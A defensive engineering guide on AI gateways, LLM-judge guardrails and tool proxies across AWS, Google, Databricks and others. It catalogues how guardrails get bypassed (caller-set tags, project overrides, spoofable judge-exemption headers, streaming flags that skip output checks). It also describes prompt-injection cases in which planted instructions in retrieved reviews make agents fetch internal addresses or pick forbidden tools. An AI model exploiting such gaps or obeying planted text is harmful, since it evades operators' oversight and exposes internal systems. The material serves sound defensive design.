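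- Tags. Callers can mark parts of a prompt for checking, and in selective mode the guardrail trusts those marks. Comprehensive mode checks everything and is the safer choice. In the January 2026 instructions, for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, the equivalent setting is `ignore`. The sample policy there uses `honor`, so someone who copies it unchanged will leave callers in charge of what gets checked.

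A mistake in the guardrail's identifier is easy to notice because, according to AWS, it makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail.

### Google's floor settings

Google's counterpart is a set of rules called floor settings, which can apply Model Armor across a whole project to models on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that they apply to `generateContent` calls to Gemini models even if the request doesn't mention Model Armor. Floor settings are separate from the load balancer extension that Song and Wang describe, so Model Armor can check a call that doesn't pass through any gateway.

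According to a comparison from Google Cloud, this Model Armor integration covers only text in non-streaming calls to Gemini models. It therefore doesn't cover applications that stream their replies or call Claude on the same platform. It also doesn't scan documents that users attach to prompts.

The command that turns on floor settings for this platform selects an inspect-only mode, which detects violations but lets the requests through. To block them, the administrator has to change the mode to `INSPECT_AND_BLOCK`. Even then, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable.

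The bigger difference from AWS is that lower-level settings can override higher ones. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project can replace or disable the settings it inherits from the organisation. On AWS, an account's guardrail is added to the organisation's and can't replace it. To enforce the organisation's settings on Google Cloud, a security team should not give project teams the role that edits floor settings, and should check each project for overrides.

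A single request can also override the floor settings by naming a Model Armor template, a saved set of filters. Google can reject new templates that are weaker than the floor if the administrator turns that check on, but a weak template created earlier may only trigger a warning. Each template also has its own inspect-only or blocking mode, so a request that names an inspect-only template might get through where the floor settings would have blocked it. This is worth testing before giving developers permission to create templates.

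| | AWS guardrail condition | AWS enforced guardrail | Google floor settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A call that names no guardrail | Bedrock refuses it | Bedrock checks it anyway | Model Armor checks it anyway |
| Calls covered | Invoke and Converse | Invoke and Converse, including streaming | Non-streaming `generateContent` calls to Gemini, text only |
| Main gaps | `bedrock-mantle`; batch jobs need their own rule | `bedrock-mantle`; regions without the setting; exempted models | Streaming, attached documents, other companies' models |
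| Can a project or account weaken the organisation's rule? | No, if it is in a service control policy | No | Yes |

A company whose models are all on Bedrock may be able to prevent most path bypasses without a private network by using an enforced guardrail and banning `bedrock-mantle`. It would still be limited to AWS's filters, because the enforced guardrail can't call the company's own judge. A company with several providers would need to configure and test a different mechanism for each, and some providers may have none. PayPal, for example, uses Google's platform for both Gemini and Claude, and floor settings there would cover at most the Gemini calls. In a deployment like that, the gateway should do the main inspection, with the provider's check as a useful backup for calls that bypass the gateway.

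## Connect the judge and decide when it runs

When the gateway does the main inspection, its guardrail often consults a judge, which adds its own credentials and traffic to the deployment. While the judge evaluates a prompt or reply, the gateway must either hold it or pass it on.

### What the judge needs

A judge needs the text to assess, the criteria to apply and a fixed way to return its verdict. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a typical call. The gateway puts the criteria and the required answer format in the system message, which carries the operator's instructions. It puts the text to assess in a separate user message. For a check that can block, the judge answers in JSON, a structured text format:

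```json
{"flagged": true, "confidence": 0.94}
```

The gateway blocks whenever `flagged` is true, whatever the confidence.

Vague criteria make a judge much less useful. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. On the paper's benchmark, a judge with only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted requests, which the researchers refined once after studying the errors, it approved 4.7%. With only a list of forbidden requests, it approved the most, 49.0%, mainly because it missed ordinary requests that had nothing to do with the agent's job. The comparison somewhat favours the permitted list, because the researchers based the benchmark's labels on that list.

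The judge reads untrusted text, which may contain instructions meant for the judge itself. Keeping that text out of the system message helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore those instructions. The gateway should therefore treat the verdict as data and validate it. A verdict is invalid if `flagged` is missing or is neither true nor false. Databricks also accepts JSON surrounded by prose, but a parser that allows this might pick up JSON that the judge was only quoting. Accepting only a single JSON object is safer. Uber's judge uses an even stricter format, a single token that means either allow or block.

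Products handle an invalid verdict differently. Databricks blocks the request, while LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a guardrail that logs a warning and lets the text through. With LiteLLM, a judge that often returns verdicts in the wrong format would let much of the traffic through unchecked.

Scores need care too. LiteLLM's judge gives each criterion a score $s_i$ from 0 to 100, and the gateway combines them using weights $w_i$ that add up to 100:

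$$s = \frac{1}{100}\sum_i w_i s_i$$

By default, the gateway blocks if $s$ is below 80. Suppose safety has a weight of 20. A reply that scores 0 for safety and 100 for everything else gets exactly 80, so it passes. Safety should have its own guardrail, so that a high score for politeness can't make up for a low score for safety.

Some judges return more than a verdict. Databricks lets a judge rewrite text before it goes to the model, for example to replace an email address with `[EMAIL]`. A judge that has followed a hidden instruction could add text of its own, so it is worth checking that only the sensitive parts changed. LiteLLM's rejection message includes the judge's reasoning, which could quote the reply that the gateway blocked. The consumer should get a plain refusal, and the reasoning should stay in the logs.

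### What the judge should lack

A judge only has to receive text and return a verdict, so the operator can take away almost everything else:

- Routes from consumers. A consumer who can reach the judge has a model with no guardrail in front of it.
- Tools. A judge with a database tool could act on an instruction hidden in the text it is reading.
- General outbound access. Without it, the judge can't send prompts and replies anywhere except back to the guardrail.
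- Permission to call the protected model. Removing this closes the W→J→M route from the worked example.

If someone then manages to mislead the judge, the result is a wrong verdict and nothing worse.

The link to the guardrail also needs encryption, because the text may contain the personal data that the check is meant to detect. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails* shows that its gateway uses unencrypted HTTP to reach a guardrail service in the same cluster until the operator adds a TLS policy.

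A judge can't be denied access to the protected model if the same model does both jobs. This is the case with the "self-check" rules in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture* describes a gateway where these rules reuse the main model, which saves the cost of a second one. But a prompt that misleads the model may well mislead it as a judge too. The design also supports separate models for content safety and for keeping conversations on topic, which are a better choice where hardware allows. Its guardrails belong to a "virtual model", a name that the gateway maps to a real model. The operator should check that consumers can't request the real model by its own name.

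### Where the judge's calls go

In Databricks, the judge has its own endpoint, the evaluator, which the gateway calls to run each check. The consumer needs permission only for the endpoint it calls itself. An evaluator that a customer sets up runs with its owner's permissions, so $K(W,J)$ in the route map can be false even though the judge checks everything W sends. The owner should preferably be a service account, because if an employee owns the evaluator and loses access to its model, the checks fail and the gateway blocks the requests.

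TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, sends the judge's calls back through that same gateway. In TrueFoundry's *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails Integration*, a small wrapper service runs NeMo Guardrails:

```
consumer -> gateway -> wrapper -> same gateway -> judge
```

The wrapper has its own key for the second call, so the judge's costs and delays appear on the same dashboards as the rest of the traffic. But the judge also shares the gateway's limits. LiteLLM's judge can use a model that the gateway also offers to consumers. If the judge's calls keep failing, the gateway may temporarily stop sending anyone's requests to that model. Giving the judge its own deployment of the model avoids this.

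The wrapper in TrueFoundry's guide has a public web address, and the error for a blocked request includes a guardrail address. A secret key protects the wrapper, but a firewall rule that admits only traffic from the gateway would also be sensible.

In August 2026, Cisco published a case study of a system in its Atlanta lab that has two clusters. One runs the models that answer users, and the other runs AI Defense, Cisco's guardrail product, with its classifiers and a small judge model, Gemma 3 4B. The split keeps the classifiers from using graphics processors that the models answering users need. It is expensive at this size because 8 of the system's 16 processors are in the AI Defense cluster.

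The AI Defense cluster needs some outbound access. It can connect to ten Cisco addresses, seven for policy and telemetry and three for software and updates. Cisco says prompts and replies stay on the premises, but it did not capture the outgoing traffic to confirm this.

Cisco's results for the guardrail were mostly good:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated single-message attacks before deployment | Ran and produced a risk report |
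| Automated attacks over several messages | Not available in this type of deployment |
| Prompt injection, through the inspection interface | Allowed the harmless prompt and blocked the injection |
| Sensitive data, through the inspection interface | Handled clean text and a US social security number correctly, but missed an API key and password |
| Prompt injection and a social security number, through the gateway | Handled both correctly |
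| Unsafe reply, through the gateway | Blocked |

Cisco traced the miss to its detectors, none of which looked for credentials. The results show that the guardrail was connected and working, but each test used only a few examples, so they are weak evidence of how often it would catch a real attack.

Cisco's design has a default-deny policy that should stop applications from bypassing the guardrails by calling a model directly. Cisco had not yet tested whether the policy blocks a forbidden connection, so anyone copying the design would need to run that test.

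Giving the judge a separate endpoint with its own credential is the simplest choice for most deployments. A separate cluster makes sense when the judge handles enough traffic to need its own hardware.

### When the judge's own calls are judged

If the gateway applies a guardrail to every model call and the judge's calls go through that gateway, each check triggers another:

```
request -> gateway -> judge call 1 -> gateway -> judge call 2 -> gateway -> ...
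```

The judge never returns a verdict, because each verdict depends on the next. The chain continues until a request times out or reaches a rate limit. The gateway would then block every request if it fails closed, or let every request through if it fails open.

TrueFoundry's integration guide uses GPT-4o mini as its example of both the judge and the model to protect. It also explains how to attach the guardrail to a model so that it covers every caller. Someone who followed both examples could create this loop, and the guide describes no safeguard against it.

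The gateway has to exempt the judge's calls from the check, and it should recognise them by something consumers don't have, such as the guardrail's certificate. If it instead exempted any request with the header `X-Judge-Call: true` or the path `/judge`, a consumer could add the header or call the path to bypass the guardrail.

The exempt identity should also be able to call only the judge. If it can call the protected model too, anyone who obtains its credential can reach that model without inspection. This restriction is impossible when one deployment is both judge and protected model, which is another reason to keep them separate.

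TrueFoundry's request header can add guardrails but can't remove those that a policy requires, according to its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*. A rule can also name the users, teams or service identities it covers. A rule that lists every caller except the judge will miss any application added later, while a rule that covers all callers and exempts only the judge's identity will include it.

Databricks breaks the loop inside the gateway, which skips any guardrails on the evaluator when it runs a check. A consumer can't claim this exemption because it applies only to calls the gateway starts. The evaluator's settings don't change, so its guardrails can still cover anyone with permission to call it directly.

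### Before the model, in parallel or after the reply

The judge can check a prompt before the model processes it or at the same time, and it can check a reply when it is complete or while the model is still generating it.

| When the judge runs | What can reach the consumer before the verdict | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model | Nothing | The model waits for the judge |
| In parallel with the model | Nothing, if the gateway holds the reply | The model already has the prompt |
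| After the full reply | Nothing, if the gateway holds the reply | The consumer waits for the whole reply and the judge |
| During streaming | Whatever the gateway has already released | The gateway can't take text back |

Running the judge in parallel with the model saves time. TrueFoundry's *Programmable Safety Rails* puts the delay from a GPT-4o-class judge at roughly 1.2 to 1.5 seconds in each direction. If a model writes 25 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes 12 seconds. With a 1.5-second check before the model runs and another after the reply, the consumer waits 15 seconds. Running the first check in parallel with the model cuts the wait to 13.5 seconds.

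Running the judge in parallel with the model call saves time, but if a provider hosts the model, the prompt has already left the company by the time the judge flags it, and cancelling the call can't undo that. A check meant to keep customer records away from a provider therefore has to finish before the call starts. TrueFoundry handles this sensibly by removing personal data before it calls the model and running only the pass-or-block checks in parallel.

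When the judge runs in parallel with a streamed reply, the gateway has to hold the model's tokens until the verdict arrives. If the model starts writing after half a second and the judge takes 1.5 seconds, about 25 tokens will be ready before then. An operator should confirm that the gateway holds them.

### Streamed replies

Users like to see text appear as the model writes it, but a judge can assess a complete reply better than a partial one. Databricks refuses streaming requests on any endpoint with an output guardrail. F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes a service that accepts streaming requests but returns the checked reply in one piece, as Cloudflare's gateway addresses do. Both options are safe, but users lose the live text.

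TrueFoundry's overview warns that output guardrails do not run if the request sets `"stream": true`. The consumer writes the request, so any consumer can switch off the output check, probably without realising it. The NeMo guide says instead that the gateway holds the full reply for the check, so this needs a test. An operator who relies on the output check should block streaming requests. TrueFoundry's guardrails also don't cover speech or real-time requests.

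A compromise is to hold back part of the reply. The gateway waits for 100 tokens, has the judge check them, releases them and repeats this for the next 100. At 25 tokens a second, this delays the first visible text by 4 seconds, plus the judge's own time. The consumer receives only text that the judge has checked. However, a reply can start harmlessly and turn harmful later, and the consumer keeps the part that has already been released.

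It also multiplies the judge's work. To understand each new piece, the judge should reread what came before. If a reply has $n$ pieces of $c$ tokens, the judge reads

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For a 1,000-token reply in pieces of 100, that is ten calls and 5,500 tokens, instead of one call and 1,000 tokens.

Cisco decided that this was too slow for DefenseClaw, its guardrail proxy, so it uses only fixed rules and text patterns while a reply is streaming. In blocking mode, the proxy holds the first 1,024 bytes, which is about 250 tokens of English and takes about 10 seconds to write at the same speed. After that, it scans whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters, so a few sentences can reach the consumer between scans. It inspects the complete text at the end, when the consumer has already seen most of it. The proxy holds requests to use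 a tool until they pass.

By default, Cisco's final inspection checks replies with patterns only, and an operator who wants a judge to read them has to change the `guardrail.detection_strategy_completion` setting. The proxy is also off by default, and when someone first turns it on, it records problems without blocking them.

### How much capacity the judge needs

If consumers send 20 requests a second and the judge reads every prompt and every reply, it has to handle up to 40 calls a second. Databricks allows up to four guardrails on prompts and four on replies, which could raise the load to 160 calls a second for the same traffic. Judging streamed 1,000-token replies in 100-token pieces would take 220 calls a second, because each request would need one call for the prompt and ten for the reply.

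The number of calls in progress also depends on how long each one takes. At 40 calls a second, a judge that takes 1.5 seconds per call has about 60 calls in progress at any moment, while one that takes 25 milliseconds has about one.

Based on Uber's figures, a fast judge seems practical. Pal and colleagues tested one on a single accelerator (a processor for running models) at 5 to 50 calls a second. The median time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 calls a second. One accelerator could therefore probably handle the 40 calls in the example, though an occasional call would be slower. These times exclude network delays.

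The judge is fast partly because it outputs only a single token. Also, about 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, so the server can reuse earlier work on that part. A judge that wrote out its reasoning or received long documents would be much slower.

Choosing a smaller model isn't always a good way to save capacity. In Uber's comparison, the smallest candidate was slightly faster than the chosen model but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%.

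Reusing verdicts for identical text also saves calls. DefenseClaw does this and discards its stored verdicts when the policy changes, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires.

### When the judge reads less than the model

A request can go through the gateway, get an "allow" verdict and still contain text that no judge has read. The operator needs to know which parts of each request and reply the judge receives.

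| System | What the judge reads in a request | What the model may also receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databricks | Text of the last user message | System prompt, earlier messages, tool data, images and audio |
| LiteLLM, before or in parallel with the model | The latest user turn, with earlier messages as context | System or tool messages, if settings exclude them from the check |
| TrueFoundry with NeMo | The latest user message | Earlier messages |
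| Cisco's lab system | The user's prompt | Documents that the application retrieves after the verdict |

Reading only the latest message keeps the judge fast and prevents one rejected message from making the gateway reject every later one. But the judge then can't detect a conversation that becomes harmful gradually, as Databricks acknowledges. LiteLLM's approach is a reasonable compromise because the judge gets the earlier messages but assesses only the new turn.

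Many applications send the whole conversation with every request, so the "earlier" messages come from the consumer each time, and the gateway may not have checked them before. The gateway could keep a record of the messages it has passed and send the judge any that aren't in the record.

The judge has to receive everything its criteria refer to. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* includes among its default criteria whether a reply follows the system prompt, so that judge needs the system prompt. Databricks doesn't send the system prompt to its judge, and advises customers not to write criteria that refer to it.

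Format differences can also hide text from the check. For requests in Google's Gemini format, Databricks reads only the first part of the last user message, although a message can have several parts. An operator can have the gateway refuse messages with more than one part. Databricks does something similar for replies. In some formats its check reads only the first of several alternative answers, so the gateway rejects requests for more than one.

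A guardrail that expects plain text cannot read compressed replies. The `Accept-Encoding` header allows the model server to compress its reply, so NGINX's gateway removes it. The gateway can still compress the reply for the consumer after the check.

Very long prompts cause a similar problem. NGINX's guardrail module can inspect only text in memory, and the server writes larger requests to a temporary file, so the gateway blocks them. Uber's system also rejects prompts that are too long for its judge, which make up about 2.1% of production traffic. Rejecting them is better than shortening them for the judge, because the model would still receive the unchecked text.

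Logs can reveal many of these differences. Databricks can record what it sent to the judge and what it sent to the model under the same request ID. Comparing the two records for a sample of ordinary traffic shows which text reached the model without going to the judge.

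## Bring retrieved documents, tools, agents and batch jobs under inspection

A gateway that checks only the user's request and the final answer can miss most of what an agent's model reads. Agents often take dozens of steps to handle one request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Between model calls, the agent adds retrieved documents and tool results to the prompt. If one of them contains a planted instruction, the model can act on it long before the gateway checks the final answer.

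Managed services can have the same gap. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* warns that when Bedrock uses a company's documents to answer a question, guardrails check the question and the generated answer but not the retrieved passages.

### Where one agent task needs checks

Suppose an employee asks an agent whether the travel policy covers a hotel bill and, if it does, to submit a claim. The agent makes three model calls and two tool calls:

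| Call | Check on the way in | Check on the way out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model decides to search the policy | The employee's request | The search request |
| 2. Search tool | Whether the agent may search these documents for this employee | The passage, for planted instructions and data the employee may not see |
| 3. Model reads the passage | The passage, now part of the prompt | The request to submit a claim |
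| 4. Expenses tool | Whether the agent may submit a claim for this employee and this amount | The confirmation, including any text from outside the company |
| 5. Model writes the answer | The confirmation, now part of the prompt | The final answer |

That makes ten checks but only six new texts, because each call's output is the next call's input. In general, a task with $m$ model calls and a tool call between each consecutive pair has $2(2m-1)$ checks and $2m$ new texts. The gateway can reuse its verdict on a text if the same text reappears under the same policy. It still has to run both permission checks, because a text can be harmless even when the agent isn't allowed to use the tool.

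A guardrail that covers only the first request and the last reply inspects two of the six texts. Even a guardrail on every model call can miss the passage if it checks only the last user message, as Databricks' does. The passage arrives as a tool message, so the last user message in call 3 is usually still the employee's original request, and the guardrail would check that same request three times. The operator has to include tool messages in the check.

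### Put the agent in front of the gateway

The agent can sit on either side of the gateway:

```
in front:  user -> agent -> gateway -> model
                   agent -> gateway -> tools

behind:    user -> gateway -> agent -> model
                              agent -> tools
```

When the agent sits in front of the gateway, every prompt and reply passes through the gateway, and each tool result passes through in the next prompt, if not sooner. The gateway receives only the first request and the last reply when the agent sits behind it. That layout also fails the deletion rule, because the agent is a consumer and needs its own route to the model, which stays open if the gateway is deleted.

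Besides putting a gateway between the agent and everything it calls, an operator can check requests before they reach the agent, as FINOS's agent gateway does. Google's Agent Gateway supports both positions. However, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* states that between the user and the agent, Model Armor checks only one type of call, and only to agents built with Google's own development kit. For other agents, the gateway between the agent and the model has to do the checking.

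Systems with several agents have more internal traffic to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's toolkit for building agents runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent reads a web page and passes a summary to a second, neither check covers the summary. In an example from Google, network rules stop two agents from connecting directly, so their messages must go through the gateway.

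Adding a guardrail to an agent can also remove protection. On Microsoft Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks for violent content but the agent's has no such check for tool calls, so nothing scans those calls or their results for violence.

### Check documents when they are stored and when they are retrieved

Checking a document before it enters the store takes little compute, because the guardrail scans it once, however often the agent retrieves it. But the check applies the policy in force at the time, and it happens before anyone knows who will request the document. The operator therefore needs to rescan the store when the policy changes, and the search tool needs to check each user's access. AWS describes two ways to protect sensitive data in such a store, and they work well together: redacting the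 data before storage and restricting retrieval by role.

Web pages and other outside content might never enter the store, so the gateway has to inspect them as they arrive. It can do this in the seven-zone layout because it fetches documents for the agent. Some file formats can still go uninspected. For example, Model Armor's integration with Agent Gateway doesn't scan PDFs or other uploaded documents, so an operator has to send those to Model Armor separately.

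### Tool calls need their own enforcement point

A gateway in front of the model can block a reply that contains a call to a forbidden tool. But it can't control the agent's code, which could change the amount on the claim or call the expenses tool without going through the model. Blocking the final answer also wouldn't undo a claim the agent had already submitted.

Content checks are also unsuited to many tool calls. A request to refund $5,000 contains no harmful language, and whether to allow it depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A tool proxy can enforce rules about who can make a call and for what purpose. It works like the gateway in front of the model: it holds the tools' credentials and checks each call, and the tools refuse connections from anything else. The operator can test this layout by rerunning the deletion check with the tools as the targets. One gateway can handle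 both model and tool calls, as in the seven-zone layout.

The agentgateway project, which develops an open-source proxy, lists eight points in an agent's run where a check could go. According to agentgateway (2026), its proxy covers the four in the table above, which are before and after each model call and each tool call.

Checks inside the agent are easier to add than checks outside it, but weaker. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides sample code that checks a user's message, each tool's inputs and each tool's result. The sample checks an input only if it is a plain string, so text inside a list or nested object reaches the tool unchecked. The code also runs in the agent's process, where a developer can leave it out. Amazon's AgentCore gateway can instead run guardrails on tool calls outside the agent's code, according to AWS's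 *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

Connecting a tool gateway may not move existing tools behind it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* explains that Foundry routes only newly created MCP tools through the gateway. Older tools keep their direct connection until someone recreates them, and some types can't use the gateway at all. An administrator can check whether the address in each tool's settings belongs to the gateway or to the original server. Google's Agent Gateway has a safer default, because it blocks unregistered tools, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*.

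### Can a prompt do the proxy's job?

Listing the permitted tools in the agent's instructions is simpler, but it relies on the model to obey. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this approach on three models with a registry of 507 tools. Each of the 200 tasks was designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a claim of special authority, and some began with a harmless step.

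Uppala ran every task in three ways. The model saw all the tools with no guidance, or saw them all with an explicit list of the permitted ones, or saw only the tools that a proxy allowed for its role. The proxy also checked each call again before passing it on, in case the model named a tool that it hadn't been shown. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
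| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list.

The percentages for prompts probably overstate the problem in normal use. Every task was adversarial, and the settings forced the model to call some tool, so it couldn't refuse. In a separate test without that requirement, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of them. Uppala also tried only one prompt template, and the three models are small and no longer recent.

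The zeros follow from the design, so more testing would not change them. A model can't use a tool that the proxy won't call, provided the agent has no other route to it. The zeros also depend on correct labels for every tool and a trustworthy record of each agent's role. Uppala's proxy doesn't cover an agent that passes work to a second agent with broader permissions.

The proxy also can't make a model use its permitted tools sensibly. With the proxy in place, Llama 3.1 8B still called a tool 71% of the time when given requests that its tools couldn't satisfy. On ordinary requests, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the prompt list to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though the proxy never refused a permitted call. Its median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, so speed is not a good reason to rely on the prompt instead.

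### VeriWeave Govern and actions that need a person

Permission to use a tool may not be enough for a consequential action, such as a change to a production system. *VeriWeave Govern* adds a third possible decision, review by a person. In its four-zone layout, the governance zone checks each proposed action $x$ against fixed rules and supporting evidence, such as an approved change ticket:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{deny} & \text{if any matching rule forbids } x\\ \text{review} & \text{otherwise, if a rule requires review, evidence is missing, or no rule matches}\\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

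An agent therefore can't get an unfamiliar action through just because nobody wrote a rule against it.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, the system chose the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. When they instead let through actions with no matching rule, it wrongly allowed 12.8%. These results show that each safeguard stops actions the rest of the system would allow. They are weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a company, because the benchmark's answer key follows the same logic as the system.

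A second test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their labels on 80% of cases, and in all 30 errors it sent an acceptable action to review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model acting as the decision-maker, matched their labels on 97.3%. Neither wrongly allowed any action, but this was easy to achieve on this set, since a simple role-based system also did so by sending 76% of cases to review.

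People had marked 80 cases as acceptable, and VeriWeave sent more than a third of them to a reviewer. The researchers warn that too many reviews can lead teams to bypass the system or approve requests mechanically. They recommend first running VeriWeave without blocking anything and comparing its decisions with existing practice. Fixed rules are still better for the final decision, because a planted instruction can't override them. A language model could help identify which rules are too strict.

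### Keep fetch tools away from internal addresses

Many agents have a tool that fetches the contents of a web address. The request comes from the server that runs the tool, so it can reach whatever that server can reach. This may include databases, administration pages and the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. On the route map, the fetch tool gives the agent an edge to each of these.

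For *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application to measure this risk. Its assistant used an unrestricted fetch tool to answer questions about concerts, and an administration service listened on the same machine's loopback address. Without protection, five of the seven models fetched internal addresses in at least some trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

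Listing the permitted addresses in the prompt stopped every direct attempt. But when the instruction was planted in a stored concert review, Llama 3.3 70B still fetched an internal page in all ten trials. Ten trials in one conversation are a small sample, but even one such failure shows that the prompt shouldn't be the only barrier.

The application can avoid much of the problem by building the address itself. For example, the model supplies a concert's identifier, and the application checks it and adds it to a fixed address. A general web search tool can't work this way and needs network rules. These rules cover connections that the agent and the fetch tool open, in order, with the first match deciding:

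```
agent
  allow -> gateway, port 443
  allow -> log store, port 6514
  deny  -> everything else

fetch tool
  allow -> log store, port 6514
  deny  -> 127.0.0.0/8, ::1              (its own machine)
  deny  -> 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12,
           192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7      (private networks)
  deny  -> 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10     (link-local, cloud metadata)
  allow -> approved sites, port 443
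  deny  -> everything else
```

The three specific `deny` lines in the fetch tool's rules matter when an approved site's name resolves to an internal address. The component that enforces the rules should look up the name itself, check the address it gets and connect to that same address. It should repeat the check if the site redirects the request.

A firewall between zones can't block loopback traffic, which never leaves the machine, so it wouldn't have protected the administration service in the test application. The fetch tool should therefore run on a machine or in a container with no other services. It should also have its own subnet, because in the general data-and-tool zone it could connect to the databases without crossing a firewall. Internal administration pages should still require a login.

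### Batch jobs

A batch job may send the model a file of thousands of prompts. If the model service reads that file from storage, a gateway that inspects ordinary requests receives only the file's location and the instruction to start the job. The service may also write its replies directly to storage, as in the earlier M→D→W path.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* lists four operations that can use a guardrail, and the operation that starts a batch job isn't among them. Operators should assume that nothing inspects Bedrock batch jobs until a test shows otherwise.

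The simplest solution is to have the job send its prompts through the gateway one at a time, perhaps overnight when there is spare capacity. If the job has to use files, the guardrail can sit between separate storage areas:

```
job -> intake -> guardrail -> checked prompts -> model

model -> raw replies -> guardrail -> released replies -> job
```

Only the guardrail should be able to write to the areas for checked prompts and released replies. Otherwise, someone could replace a file after the guardrail had checked it. The job must not be able to read the raw replies or start a model job on files from the intake area.

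### Embeddings

Search tools use embedding models to find related passages. Bedrock's guardrails don't support these models or the reranking models that sort search results. Neither type produces a written reply to check, but the input can contain personal data, and with a hosted model it goes to the provider. So the gateway should run its own check before sending the text. Indexing jobs are easy to overlook because they can send a company's entire document collection to an embedding model without any user making a request.

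### Voice

Guardrails often don't cover audio. Microsoft's guardrails exclude audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. If an application transcribes speech, sends the text to a text model and reads the answer aloud, the gateway can inspect the text going to and from that model. A model that takes in and produces speech directly has no text step for the gateway to inspect.

PayPal's voice route forwards audio as it arrives and supports more than 2,000 simultaneous calls of up to 30 minutes each. Sasidharan and colleagues report access logs and proxy metrics for these calls but no inspection of their content. They describe the check for sensitive data only for the gateway's main interface. PayPal may check transcripts elsewhere, but a company that copies the published design should mark the voice route as uninspected.

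An operator can inspect direct speech by transcribing both sides of the call and sending the text to the guardrail. The gateway then has to either hold the model's audio until the verdict arrives, which causes pauses, or play it immediately and end the call if the check fails. Playing it immediately is probably more practical for customer support, although the caller may hear the problem sentence before the call ends.

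Access to the voice route should also be limited. Real-time interfaces may accept typed text as well as audio, so an application with a voice credential could send text prompts that nothing inspects. If a voice agent can issue refunds or change accounts, those actions should go through the tool proxy, which can check them even when nothing has inspected the audio.

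## Decide what happens when inspection fails, is switched off or is compromised

A request can take the approved route and still reach the model unchecked. The guardrail may be down or too slow, someone may have set it to record problems without blocking them, or an intruder may control the gateway. The operator should decide in advance which checks stop traffic when they can't finish (fail closed) and which let it through (fail open).

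### How traffic on the right route goes unchecked

A gateway needs a limit on how long it waits for a guardrail's verdict. Databricks allows each guardrail call two attempts of 15 seconds each, then blocks the request. If a gateway instead fails open, letting the request through, its timeout determines how much traffic goes unjudged. At 30 calls a second, the slowest 1% of calls to Uber's judge took more than 100 milliseconds, so a gateway that failed open after 100 milliseconds would leave about 10,000 of every million requests unjudged, even with the judge working normally.

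Overload is worse. Suppose 40 calls a second arrive at a judge that can handle 30. The queue grows by 10 calls a second, so after 45 seconds a new call waits 15 seconds, which is Databricks' limit for one attempt. From then on, at least a quarter of the calls can't get a verdict in time, and retries add to the load. The gateway should therefore limit each consumer's rate before calling the judge. Otherwise one busy batch job could make everyone's checks fail.

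Other errors, such as an expired credential for the judge, last until somebody fixes them. Databricks returns different codes for a block (`BAD_REQUEST`), a timeout (`DEADLINE_EXCEEDED`) and a refused permission (`PERMISSION_DENIED`), so an engineer can quickly tell whether the guardrail blocked a request or failed. It can also send the judge's calls to a backup model after a rate-limit or server error. Its documentation doesn't list timeouts as a trigger, so it is worth testing the backup with a slow judge as well as one that is down.

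Some operators save money by judging only a sample of the traffic, which can show that a problem exists but can't replace a guardrail. If the judge checks a share $p$ of replies, the chance that it checks at least one of $k$ harmful ones is $1-(1-p)^k$. With a 10% sample and 22 harmful replies, that chance is 90%, but on average about 20 of the harmful replies reach consumers unchecked.

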